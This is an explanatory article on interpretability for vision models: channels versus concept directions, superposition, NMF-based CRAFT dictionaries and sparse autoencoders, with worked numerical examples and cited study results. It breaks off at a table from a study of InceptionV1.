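# Visualising sparse dictionary features and concept directions in vision models

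## Channels, directions and pictures of what they respond to

Feature visualisation means making pictures that show what the internal parts of an image-processing neural network respond to. Researchers developed it largely for classifiers, networks that assign a photograph to one of many categories, because it is hard to tell from millions of trained weights which visual patterns such a network has learned. For most of the 2010s they usually studied a single channel, one number in the long list that each layer computes. Since about 2022 many researchers have instead studied directions, which are weighted mixtures of channels. They find these mixtures with an algorithm, often non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and then make pictures for them much as they did for channels. Researchers who study directions often claim that each direction responds to one visual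 pattern while a channel responds to several, and that pictures of directions represent the network more accurately.

### Activations, channels and directions

A convolutional network runs the same set of pattern detectors at every position of an image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes the output of one layer as a three-dimensional block of numbers called activations, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. The activations at a single position x form a vector, a(x), with one coordinate per channel. A layer with a 14 by 14 grid of positions and 512 channels turns a photograph into 196 vectors of 512 numbers each.

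Similarly, a vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and carries one vector per patch from layer to layer. Many designs add a vector for the whole image. Some studies average the vectors over positions to get a single vector per image, as Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) did for convolutional layers in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*.

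A channel is one coordinate of a(x). Much of the literature calls it a neuron. A direction is any vector u with the same number of coordinates, and its response to an image is the readout

a(x)·u = a₁(x)u₁ + a₂(x)u₂ + … + aₙ(x)uₙ.

If u has a one in place i and zeros everywhere else, the readout is the i-th activation. So every channel is also a direction, one of the basis vectors of the space, and comparing channels with other directions means comparing one set of axes with another. The picture for a combination of channels can show a pattern that neither channel's picture shows alone. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) added a channel that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics, and the picture they made for the sum was a black-and-white mosaic.

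A concept direction is a direction that an algorithm has learned from a layer's activations, and a dictionary is the set of all concept directions learned for that layer. A unit is the channel or concept direction that a picture is meant to explain.

### Kinds of picture

The simplest way to visualise a unit is to show real photographs that it responds to strongly. A researcher runs a dataset through the network, sorts the images by the unit's readout and displays the top few, often cropped to the region where the response was strongest. These exemplar images resemble inputs the network might receive in use, and the researcher can also look further down the ranking to see what excites the unit only moderately. However, a photograph contains much besides the pattern the unit responds to, so a unit whose top images all show boats may respond to hulls or to water. *Language Models Can Explain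 Visual Features via Steering* (2026) accordingly treats top-activating images as correlational evidence, unlike evidence from intervening on the network.

A heatmap shows where in one image a unit responds. The readouts at all positions form a coarse grid, which software stretches to the size of the image and lays over it. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) kept only the regions where a channel's readout was in its top 0.5 per cent across the dataset. They then measured how well these regions overlapped with areas that people had labelled "lamp" or "wheel". A heatmap alone does not show which property the unit responds to. If a patch over a red car door is bright, the unit could be responding to redness, doors or glossy surfaces.

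To make a synthetic visualisation, an optimiser starts from random noise instead of a photograph and changes the pixels step by step to raise the readout. *Feature Visualization* argues that this separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause, since the optimiser should add water to a picture of a hull only if water raises the readout. But a single optimised image tends to show one extreme case. For a channel in GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1, the basic procedure produced something like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the researchers optimised several images to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the channel seemed better described as responding to fur texture. The exemplar images were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

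### Why channels came first

The architecture is part of the reason. Most layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights and then apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the nonlinear function, no axis would be special, because an engineer could rotate every activation vector, build the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights, and have a network that behaves identically. With the ReLU, rotating first can change the result. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back returns (1, −1).

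Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. Such a basis makes patterns more likely to line up with channels but doesn't guarantee it. The channels of convolutional networks have a privileged basis, and so do the coordinates inside a transformer's MLP blocks, where a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate. The residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer block adds its output, has no privileged basis, so there is no particular reason to expect its coordinates to mean anything. A residual-stream coordinate in a vision transformer is therefore a weaker baseline for judging a concept direction than a convolutional channel is.

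The other reason is that many early channels looked meaningful. Researchers were prepared for this by decades of neuroscience on single cells that fire for lines of a given orientation or for faces. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the case in most detail for channels in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Synthetic visualisations of these channels consist of curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, one channel gradually stopped responding and the channel for the next orientation started. Later channels that respond to circles and spirals use the curve channels' outputs as one would expect. This evidence does not rule out that the curve channels also respond to some rare stimulus that nobody has found.

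Researchers disagreed from early on about whether channels deserved this attention. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found no difference in meaningfulness between individual high-level channels and random combinations of them. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the activation space of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier that they had trained to recognise scenes. The layer has 256 channels. After the rotation, the number of distinct labelled concepts that matched some unit fell by 80 per cent, although a network that then reversed the rotation would classify every image exactly as before. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, reports a significant loss in both networks tested. *Feature Visualization* reports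 that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than channels do.

The rotation result is solid evidence that individual channels match concepts better than random directions do, at least for concepts in the labelled dataset. The experiment did not test directions chosen to match concepts, so it does not show that the channel axes are the best ones available. Bau and colleagues cite earlier work in which a concept often lined up with a combination of several channels.

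### Polysemantic channels and superposition

Channel 55 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether these share some subtle property, but rejected the idea because the synthetic visualisations show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny bodywork. A unit like this is called polysemantic. A monosemantic unit responds to a single recognisable pattern, though the pattern's appearance can vary. For example, a channel that responds to dog heads seen from the left, the right and the front is monosemantic. Polysemantic channels can also produce confusing visualisations. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a unit in a late layer for which optimisation kept producing the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever image it started from.

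Klindt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a layer of only two channels and images of cars, cats and horses. The first channel fires for both cars and cats, so the images that activate it most strongly are a mix of the two. Yet a person looking at the plane spanned by the two channels can pick out three directions, one for each kind of image. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a car produces the activations (0.5, 0.87), a cat (0.5, −0.87) and a horse (−1, 0), which are three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. Activations can be negative before a ReLU. Suppose also that the activations add up when an image contains more than one of the three.

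| Image contains | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Readout along the car direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Cat | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| Horse | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Car and cat | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of channel 1 does not distinguish a car from a cat. The car direction, a mixture of both channels, is positive only when a car is present. When all three patterns are present, as in the last row, their arrows cancel and the layer's output is zero. Two channels can therefore represent three patterns only if the patterns rarely occur together.

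According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can store more patterns than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, a very small network had to store five artificial features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, it stored only the two most important. At 80 per cent sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent four times in five, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

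The evidence from real vision networks is more anecdotal. *Zoom In* traces a channel in InceptionV1 that responds cleanly to cars, with windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no such channel, and the car signal is spread over several channels that mostly respond to dogs. The researchers' explanation is that cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so later layers can still separate the two and the network saves a channel. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results apply to full-sized networks.

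The table also relies on the assumption that activations add, which has some direct support in a vision transformer. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added the activation vectors for an image of an elephant and an image of a pink ball, and found that the sum closely resembled the vector for an image with both. The same was true of ten further examples. Additivity makes it reasonable to look for directions, but it does not establish that a layer holds more patterns than channels.

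Polysemantic channels do not establish superposition, because they can have other causes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) lists several, including a simple rotation of the patterns away from the channel axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that polysemantic units appear even in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. The cause affects what kind of dictionary is needed. If training has only rotated the patterns, a dictionary with as many directions as channels, all at right angles, would recover them. Under superposition, the dictionary needs more directions than the layer has channels, so they cannot all be at right angles.

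Well before regrouping channels became a research programme, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) applied NMF to a layer's activations, flattening them into a table of positions by channels and splitting it into a handful of groups. The aim was to reduce thousands of numbers to something a person could take in, but each image needed its own factorisation. Concept directions in the later sense stay fixed across a whole dataset. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as the dominant remedy for polysemantic channels.

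### What "better" could mean

The claim that directions are better than channels combines three questions. Does the unit respond to one pattern? Is its picture faithful, meaning that it shows what drives the unit on real images? Does the network use the unit, meaning that the network's output depends on it? A unit can do well on any of these and badly on another, as three invented cases show.

Even when a direction is monosemantic, the photographs that activate it most strongly can be misleading. For example, a direction might respond only to diagonal orange-and-white stripes, which appear in the dataset almost only on road-maintenance lorries. Its nine strongest photographs would then all show lorries, and anyone looking at them would label the direction "lorry".

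Suppose a channel responds equally to cat faces and car fronts, and its panel shows several close crops of each. Blanking out the cropped regions stops the channel from responding. The panel is therefore a faithful picture of a polysemantic unit.

Finally, suppose a direction u responds only to the date that old cameras printed in the corner of a photograph. The exemplar images show dates, the heatmaps highlight them, and covering the date brings the readout to zero. Suppose also that only the next layer receives these activations, and that all its weight vectors are orthogonal to u. Removing the activations' component along u would then change nothing later in the network, so u has no effect on classification even though it is monosemantic and its picture is faithful.

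Looking at more pictures would not reveal the third case. Revealing it requires an intervention, such as the one in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), which examined what a single channel contributes to classification accuracy and which properties of a channel predict its contribution.

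## Concept directions from non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of activations by adding together varying amounts of a small set of directions, never subtracting any. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied NMF to one image at a time. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, applied it to many images of one class together, so that those images share a single dictionary. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, extended this into a method that researchers still use. For example, *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) takes its concepts from CRAFT's factorisation step.

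### How CRAFT builds a dictionary

To explain a class such as "chain saw", CRAFT starts from images that the network classified as chain saws. Fel and colleagues use the network's predictions rather than human labels because using only correctly classified images could hide the network's biases. CRAFT cuts random crops from these images, enlarges each crop to the network's input size and records the activations at a late layer. In a convolutional network, it averages the activations over all positions, so each crop becomes a single vector. Crops are fairly safe inputs because modern networks often train on them. An earlier method, ACE, cut out irregular segments and filled the rest of the frame with a constant value, which could itself affect the activations.

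Stacking the vectors gives a matrix A with one row per crop and one column per channel. NMF then looks for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ UWᵀ, with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0,

and minimises the squared error ½‖A − UWᵀ‖². Each column of W is a concept direction. Each row of U holds the codes for one crop, so the approximation for crop i is

aᵢ ≈ Uᵢ₁w₁ + Uᵢ₂w₂ + … + Uᵢᵣwᵣ.

The number of directions, r, was 25 in all the CRAFT experiments, far smaller than the number of crops or channels.

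Because all the numbers are non-negative, one direction cannot cancel part of another. If a direction includes a channel that a crop does not activate, using that direction adds an error to the approximation of that channel that no other direction can remove. This favours directions that correspond to parts of a scene, such as a saw blade or a tree trunk, over directions that describe a whole scene and would need correcting.

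Finding the best U and W exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Solvers therefore fix one matrix while finding the best values for the other, then switch their roles and repeat until the error stops falling. Each step is easy to solve, but the result can depend on the starting values. Fel and colleagues found little variation between runs, though they acknowledge that the solution is not guaranteed to be unique.

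### Three crops and two exact factorisations

An example with invented numbers shows when we can and cannot use the squared error to choose between dictionaries. A layer has three channels, and three crops produce the activations in the second column of the table. One dictionary consists of the channels, (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Another consists of the three rows of A, (1,1,0), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1).

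| Crop | Activations | Codes if the directions are the channels | Codes if the directions are the rows of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Both dictionaries rebuild A exactly and contain no negative numbers, so the squared error does not favour either. But each channel responds to two of the crops, while each direction in the second dictionary has a non-zero code for only one. If the crops show three different patterns, a researcher would want the second dictionary, which differs in having sparser codes, with three non-zero entries instead of six.

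CRAFT's objective contains no term that rewards sparse codes. Fel and colleagues argue that non-negativity encourages zeros in both U and W, but in this example the two trade off, since the dictionary with the sparser codes has twice as many non-zero entries in its directions. In practice the small value of r provides much of the constraint, because 25 directions are too few to copy all the channels of a layer.

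With a small dictionary of only two directions for the three crops, the lowest possible sum of squared errors is 1. NMF can reach it by keeping (1,1,0) and replacing the other two rows with their average, (½,½,1), or by averaging either of the other two pairs instead. Which pair of crops the user sees presented as one concept depends on where the solver stops.

The example also shows that a code differs from the readout a(x)·u of the previous section. The readout along (1,1,0) is 2 for the first crop and 1 for each of the others, so it responds to all three. The code singles out the first crop because the solver fits all the directions together, and the other two directions already account for the second and third crops. The selectivity of a concept direction found by NMF therefore depends on the other directions in its dictionary.

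### Codes for a new image

Once W is fixed, CRAFT takes a new image's activation vector a and finds the non-negative codes u that minimise ½‖a − uWᵀ‖². This is non-negative least squares, which is easy to solve with standard solvers. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) gives a fast version that computes the ordinary least-squares solution, sets its negative entries to zero, and then improves the result in small steps, setting negative entries to zero after each one.

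Suppose a fourth crop activates only the first channel, giving (1,0,0), and the dictionary consists of the three rows above. Ordinary least squares rebuilds the crop exactly with codes (0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Removing the negative code leaves (0.5, 0, 0.5), which rebuilds (1, 0.5, 0.5). The small steps then lead to (0.33, 0, 0.33), which rebuilds (0.67, 0.33, 0.33), the closest match the dictionary allows. A dictionary made of the individual channels would have rebuilt this crop exactly. The dictionary with sparser codes fits the crops that produced it but loses information about a crop unlike them.

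*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes this restriction geometrically. The vectors that a dictionary can build with non-negative codes form a cone with its tip at zero. The dictionary can only approximate an activation vector outside the cone, such as (1,0,0) here, with a point on the cone's surface.

### Sub-concepts, importance and heatmaps

Late layers produce similar activations for everything in the same class, so the crops for a single concept direction can look like a mixture. For such a concept, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops with the highest codes, records their activations at an earlier layer and factorises those activations. The resulting directions are sub-concepts of the original one. They lie in a different layer's activation space, so they do not add up to the original direction and are linked to it only through the crops.

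A direction that helps to rebuild activations need not affect the classification. CRAFT estimates the effect by multiplying each code by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilding the activations from the altered codes and running the rest of the network on them. If Y is the resulting class score and Mᵢ the random multiplier for concept i, the concept's importance is its total Sobol index,

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

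A concept's importance is the share of the variation in the score that would remain, on average, if all the other multipliers were held fixed. For example, if the score were 3M₁ + M₂, the first concept would have an importance of 0.9, the second 0.1 and any other concept 0. When two concepts affect the score only in combination, their shared effect counts towards the importance of both, so the importances can add up to more than 1.

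These scores describe how the network behaves on rebuilt activations, which may differ from how it behaves on the real ones. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 classifier had labelled correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "Train", accuracy fell from 100 to 40 per cent. The squared error can be small despite such a change because the classifier may give a large weight to the part that the reconstruction lost. When they penalised any difference between the class probabilities before and after reconstruction while learning the dictionary, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. However, because the penalty trains the reconstructions to agree with the network's predictions, that agreement is weaker evidence that the directions were already present in the network.

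CRAFT also makes a heatmap for each concept. Averaging over positions has removed any record of where the concept was, so the heatmap is made by finding which pixels affect the code. The code comes from an iterative solver and has no simple formula to differentiate. Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which needs only the conditions that the finished solution satisfies. At the solution, each code is either zero or at a value where a small change in either direction would increase the error. Differentiating these conditions shows how the codes change when the activations change, without retracing the solver's steps.

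For the fourth crop above, the second code is zero and stays zero under small changes. The conditions then make the first code equal to (a₁ + 2a₂ − a₃)/3, where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the three activations. Raising a₃ lowers this code even though its direction, (1,1,0), does not include the third channel. This happens because the solver shifts weight to (1,0,1), which also accounts for part of the first channel. A heatmap for one concept can therefore depend on which other concepts are in the dictionary.

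The network's ordinary gradients connect the activations to the pixels, so any gradient-based heatmap method can then produce a heatmap for a concept. Fel and colleagues use Grad-CAM, a common one, in their main example. Methods that cover parts of an image and record what changes do not need the derivative of the codes, since they can solve for the codes again for each altered image.

### What users see and how well it helped them

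For each concept, CRAFT shows the crops with the highest codes and the concept's importance for the class, and can add a synthetic visualisation of the direction. For an individual image, it also shows a heatmap for each concept. The six concepts displayed for "chain saw" seem to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The researchers chose these names by interpreting the crops, as CRAFT does not label the concepts. In another example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when shovelling snow.

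Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. In each of three rounds, participants recruited online studied five images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without an explanation. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

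| Task | CRAFT | CRAFT without heatmaps | ACE | Best conventional heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a biased classifier | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves from a palaeobotanical dataset | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

On huskies and wolves, accuracy averaged about 94 per cent with CRAFT and 62 per cent without explanations. On leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmaps was only 0.02, too small to mean much with 32 people in the CRAFT group. On foxes, people did worse with CRAFT's explanations than with none, and no other method beat that baseline. The paper lists participants only for the two versions of CRAFT and for ACE, so the other scores seem to come from the earlier study that designed the benchmark. If so, differences between the two groups of participants could explain some of the gap.

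A second pair of tests concerned the concepts themselves, with 36 participants who worked in machine learning and 37 who did not. In the first test, participants saw five crops from the same class, four from one concept and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The experts were right 70.2 per cent of the time for ordinary concepts and 74.8 per cent for sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). For the non-experts, the rates were 61.1 and 67.0 per cent (p = 0.043).

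In the second test, participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the crops of a concept or with those of one of its sub-concepts. Both groups chose the sub-concept about three times in four. Some of this preference is expected, because a sub-concept's crops come from a narrower selection and should resemble one another more. The odd-one-out test is better evidence that the crops belong together. Neither test included channels, which later psychophysics experiments compared with CRAFT's directions.

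### One problem with different constraints

NMF is one of several ways to learn a dictionary. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main methods all minimise the same error, ‖A − UWᵀ‖², and differ in their constraints on U and W. The table gives these constraints, with results from the penultimate layer of a ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes.

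| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Share of codes that are zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Each crop has one code equal to 1 and the rest 0 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Directions have length 1 and are at right angles | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | Codes and directions are non-negative | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A neural network computes the codes, and at most K per crop are non-zero | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

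Instability here means how much the directions change when the method runs on different subsets of the images.

K-means sorts the crops into groups and uses the average of each group as a direction. With three groups, it would find the second dictionary in the three-crop example. But because each crop can belong to only one group, K-means can't represent a crop as part blade and part tree trunk.

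PCA picks the directions that reconstruct the activations with the least error. In the three-crop example, if the average is not subtracted first, PCA's first direction points along (1,1,1) and responds equally to all three crops. Every other direction must be at right angles to that one, so it must contain negative numbers. PCA can therefore reconstruct some activations as negative, which a layer ending in a ReLU never outputs. Directions at right angles to each other also fit overlapping patterns poorly.

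An SAE replaces the solver with a small neural network that computes the codes directly from the activations. It also explicitly limits the number of non-zero codes, the criterion missing from the squared error in the three-crop example.

Fel and colleagues concluded that NMF offers the best compromise. In all three networks they tested, it came between the other two methods on each measure in the table. That conclusion depends on priorities, because K-means was more stable than NMF in every network and would be the choice for someone who cared most about getting the same concepts every time.

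Human tests give a separate reason to prefer NMF to PCA. Zhang and colleagues, who developed ICE, showed 157 people an image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five panels from the same class showed the same concept. They excluded anyone who scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
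| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF concepts were clearly more recognisable to people than PCA concepts in all three cases, but their lead over K-means concepts was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Although PCA produced the least recognisable concepts, it preserved the original predictions best when Zhang and colleagues ran the classifiers on reconstructed activations.

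CRAFT describes a whole crop with one averaged vector, while ICE skips the averaging and makes every position of every image a separate row of A. ICE therefore describes many small regions and gets a coarse heatmap without further work. It factorises all the positions together, and nothing in the calculation ties a direction to a place, although the CRAFT paper objects that ICE yields different concepts for grass at the top and at the bottom of a picture.

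### Negative activations and single-class dictionaries

NMF requires non-negative activations. Layers that end in a ReLU satisfy this, but the residual stream of a vision transformer generally does not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that preprocessing to remove negative values may distort the activation space. It points to Semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in the directions but keeps the codes non-negative. However, the directions can then partly cancel one another, which weakens the argument that each should correspond to a part.

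When NMF is fitted to a single class, it needs enough images of that class, and it returns as many directions as the user requests, whether or not the network has learned anything. When Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights, it still produced concepts for "chain saw", which mainly grouped crops by colour. These concepts looked very different from those from a trained network, but the test shows that a panel of similar crops is not enough to establish that a network has learned a concept.

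A direction may also look monosemantic only because every crop comes from the same class. The GoogLeNet channel that responds to both cats and cars would seem to detect only cars if a researcher showed only crops of cars. Similarly, the "blade" direction learned from chain-saw images might respond to something unrelated in pictures of kitchens or fish. To compare it fairly with a channel, a researcher would need to run both on the same wide range of images.

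With 25 directions per class, CRAFT produces 25,000 directions for the thousand classes in ImageNet. Fel and colleagues point out that this combined dictionary has more directions than the layer has channels, as the superposition hypothesis would require. But CRAFT learns each class's directions separately, so grass could appear as a slightly different direction in the dictionaries for several dog breeds. The method has no step that matches these directions or determines whether the network treats them as one pattern.

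## Concept directions from sparse autoencoders

CRAFT needs a separate dictionary for each class, whereas an SAE learns one dictionary for a whole layer from images of all classes. The SAE has a single hidden layer, whose values are the codes, and it learns to reproduce the activation vector it receives. Training doesn't change the weights of the network under study, only those of the SAE.

Most of the method comes from research on language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) broke down the activations of 512 channels in a one-layer language model into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions.

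### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation vector x, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard SAE as

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The encoder matrix, W_enc, has one row for each code. The encoder subtracts a constant vector b_pre from x, takes the readout along each row, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. The columns of the decoder matrix, W_dec, are the concept directions, one for each code. The decoder multiplies each direction by its code, sums the results and adds b_pre back.

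Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared error, as in NMF. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the codes, since none of them is negative. A larger λ produces sparser codes and a worse reconstruction. Halving every code and doubling the length of every direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Bricken and colleagues keep each direction at length one.

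As in Semi-NMF, a direction may contain negative numbers, so researchers can also apply SAEs to the residual stream of a vision transformer.

The expansion factor is the number of codes divided by the number of channels. Superposition is a reason to choose a factor above one, but neither it nor the reconstruction error determines how large the factor should be. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary, with a direction for every possible vector, could reconstruct each activation perfectly using one active code but would reveal nothing about the network.

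### Three patterns in a plane

In the two-channel layer from the first section, a car, a cat and a horse produce three arrows of length one, d₁, d₂ and d₃, at 120 degrees to one another. This example shows what an SAE can and cannot recover. Suppose the SAE has learned exactly these directions and computes each code as zᵢ = ReLU(dᵢ·x), with no biases.

| Image contains | Activations | Codes for car, cat, horse | Reconstruction |
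|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (0.5, 0.87) | 1, 0, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) |
| Car and cat | (1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

A car alone has a readout of 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readouts, and the reconstruction is exact. When a cat is also present, each contributes −0.5 to the other's readout, so both codes drop to 0.5 and the reconstruction is half the right size. When all three patterns are present, the reconstruction is exact, but all three codes are 0 and so don't indicate any of the patterns.

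Better weights would not solve this, because no single layer of ReLU units can give the car a code of 1 both when it is alone and when it appears with either animal, and a code of 0 when it is absent. A solver like the one CRAFT uses could do better, since the non-negative codes that reconstruct the pair exactly with the smallest sum are 1, 1 and 0. Bricken and colleagues preferred the weaker encoder, partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger solver might extract patterns that the network cannot access. The network's next layer also applies weights and a nonlinear function to the activations, so it is subject to much the same interference as the encoder.

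The same arrows show why the loss needs a penalty. If the codes are instead zᵢ = ⅔dᵢ·x + 1, a car alone gives 1.67, 0.67 and 0.67. The three arrows add up to zero, so 0.67 of each cancels and exactly one car remains. This encoder also rebuilds the pair perfectly, so its squared error is lower than the sparse encoder's. But all three codes are active on every image, so none of them shows whether its pattern is present.

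These codes always sum to 3, while the sparse encoder's codes sum to 1 for either a single pattern or a pair. If one image in ten shows a pair and the rest show one pattern, the average loss is 0.025 + λ for the sparse encoder and 3λ for the dense encoder, so the sparse encoder has the lower loss when λ is above 0.0125. If every image showed a pair, λ would have to exceed 0.125. The less often patterns occur together, the smaller the SAE's average reconstruction error from describing them separately.

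### Replacing the penalty with a fixed count

The L1 penalty also shrinks the codes that should be active. For a car alone, the code c that minimises (1 − c)² + λc is 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the optimal code is 0.9 instead of 1.

A TopK SAE avoids this by keeping the k largest codes and setting the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)).

The loss is then the squared error, and the researcher chooses the number of active codes directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. On GPT-2 small, a language model, Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version at the same level of sparsity, and the gap grew with dictionary size. But every input gets the same number of codes, so with k = 1, the SAE in the example would have to drop either the car or the cat. BatchTopK, a common variant, applies the limit to a batch of inputs as a whole, so a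 crowded patch can use more codes than a patch of sky.

### Detecting a pattern and writing it back

In the example, the same arrow is used to detect the car and rebuild it. Most SAEs instead learn an encoder vector, which determines when a code is active, and a separate decoder vector, which the code adds to the reconstruction. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* describes this as a difference between the methods of two early research teams, one of which forced the two vectors to be the same.

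Separate encoder and decoder vectors help when patterns overlap. For example, one pattern might have the direction (1, 0) and another (0.8, 0.6). If the SAE used (1, 0) to detect the first pattern, the second pattern alone would produce a code of 0.8 for the first. The encoder vector (1, −1.33) avoids this error because its readout is 1 for the first pattern and 0 for the second. The decoder vector must still be (1, 0), because that is what the first pattern contributes to the activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.6, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

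Real SAEs show gaps of this size. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another small language model and found a median similarity of 0.5 between the two vectors. He concluded that they should not be forced to match. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean of 0.57 for an SAE on text embeddings, with lower similarity for directions that had a close neighbour in the dictionary, as the example would predict. Similarity also varies between models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports a mean of about 0.8 for SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-9B and much lower values on Llama-3.1-8B.

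This matters for exemplar images because they depend on the codes, and therefore on the encoder. Treating the decoder vector as the concept direction and ranking photographs by their readout along it may give a different set of images. In the example above, the readout along (1, 0) would be high for photographs of the second pattern.

### Unused codes

Some codes stop responding to any input during training. Once a ReLU code is zero for every input, the reconstruction no longer depends on its weights, so training has no signal to revive it. Gao and colleagues call a code dead if it has not been active in the last 10 million inputs. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of codes died in their experiments. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million codes, they reduced this to 7 per cent by starting with each encoder vector equal to its decoder vector and adding a loss term that trains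 dead codes to reconstruct whatever the active codes missed. Bricken and colleagues instead periodically reset the encoder weights of dead codes to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly.

A low share of dead codes does not mean the rest are useful. Nanda found no dead codes in his replication, but more than half were active on fewer than one input in 10,000. Almost all of these had nearly the same encoder vector, and a single input activated 95 per cent of them. Conversely, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that many codes counted as dead still respond, but too rarely for the usual test to detect.

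### Gorton's study of InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to InceptionV1, the network whose individual channels researchers had studied most closely. She trained one SAE for each of five early layers, using the L1 penalty.

| Layer | λ | Expansion factor | Activations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 0.0000001 | 2 | Whole layer |
| conv2d1 | 0.000005 | 4 | Whole layer |
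| conv2d2 | 0.000005 | 4 | Whole layer |
| mixed3a | 0.0000035 | 8 | 3×3 branch |
| mixed3b | 0.0000035 | 8 | 5×5 branch |

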